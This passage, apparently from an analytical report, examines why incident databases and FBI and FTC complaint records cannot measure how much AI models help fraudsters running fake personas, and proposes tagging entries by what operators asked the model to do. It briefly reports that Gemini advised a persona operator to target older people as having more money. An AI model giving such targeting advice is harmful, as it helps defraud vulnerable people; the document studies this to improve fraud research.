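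Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would leave out the attempts that failed, so it couldn't show how easily someone with a model can succeed. Suppose 90 people made money from AI personas last year. The success rate would be 90% if 100 people tried, but only 0.09% if 100,000 tried. Measuring uplift also requires the success rate of similar people who had no model.

| | Took money | Took nothing |
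|---|---|---|
| Operators with a model | A few appear in incident databases, and more in complaints | Almost no record |
| Operators without a model | Complaints include them but rarely identify them | Almost no record |

Nobody knows how often operators succeed, either with AI or without it. The incident databases have no data on operators who work without AI, because they accept only cases that involve it.

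Even if victims reported fraud more thoroughly, their complaints wouldn't reveal whether a model had given the operator strategic advice. Emily Hart's followers saw pictures and captions. A suspicious follower could have reported the pictures as artificial, but he couldn't have seen that a model had chosen people like him as the audience. Researchers therefore can't use complaints to estimate how much persona fraud relies on such advice.

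### What the records are good for

Complaints are better at showing who loses money and where scammers find victims. People aged 60 or over filed 44% of confidence and romance complaints to the FBI in 2025 and reported 63% of the losses. That fits Gemini's advice that older people have more money to spend, but it doesn't show their politics. Nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam said it had started on social media, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Victims also said that scammers often adapted their story to the victim's profile, so tailoring is common in practice, though these reports don't show how much it adds to scammers' takings.

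Incident databases are useful for learning how a scam works and finding cases that deserve a proper investigation. Atherton's list, for example, shows scammers reusing the same fake endorsement with different local politicians in Guernsey, Malta and Cyprus. A bank or a platform can act on that pattern without knowing how much AI contributed.

The databases would be much more useful for studying uplift if each entry recorded what the operator had asked the model to do. Entries could be marked with one or more categories, such as giving advice, producing content, holding a conversation or writing code. "Unknown" would have to be a separate category, because an entry that doesn't mention advice may currently mean either that there was none or that nobody checked.

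Most entries in a field for what the operator used AI to do would be marked "unknown", since victims can't fill it in. But the information is available whenever an operator talks, leaves files exposed or uses a model whose maker publishes the case. Emily Hart's entry would list advice, a written backstory and pictures, and Patriot Bait's would list posts, code and a chatbot.

Even a modest number of completed entries would help. If the operators' requests to the model were known for 40 persona frauds and none were for advice, advice would probably play a part in fewer than about 7% of such cases (the one-sided 95% limit), assuming the 40 were typical. If 20 of the operators had asked for advice, researchers could compare how they chose their audiences with how the other 20 did. They could also look up what each operator had earned before asking the model, a baseline that a list of harms leaves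 out.
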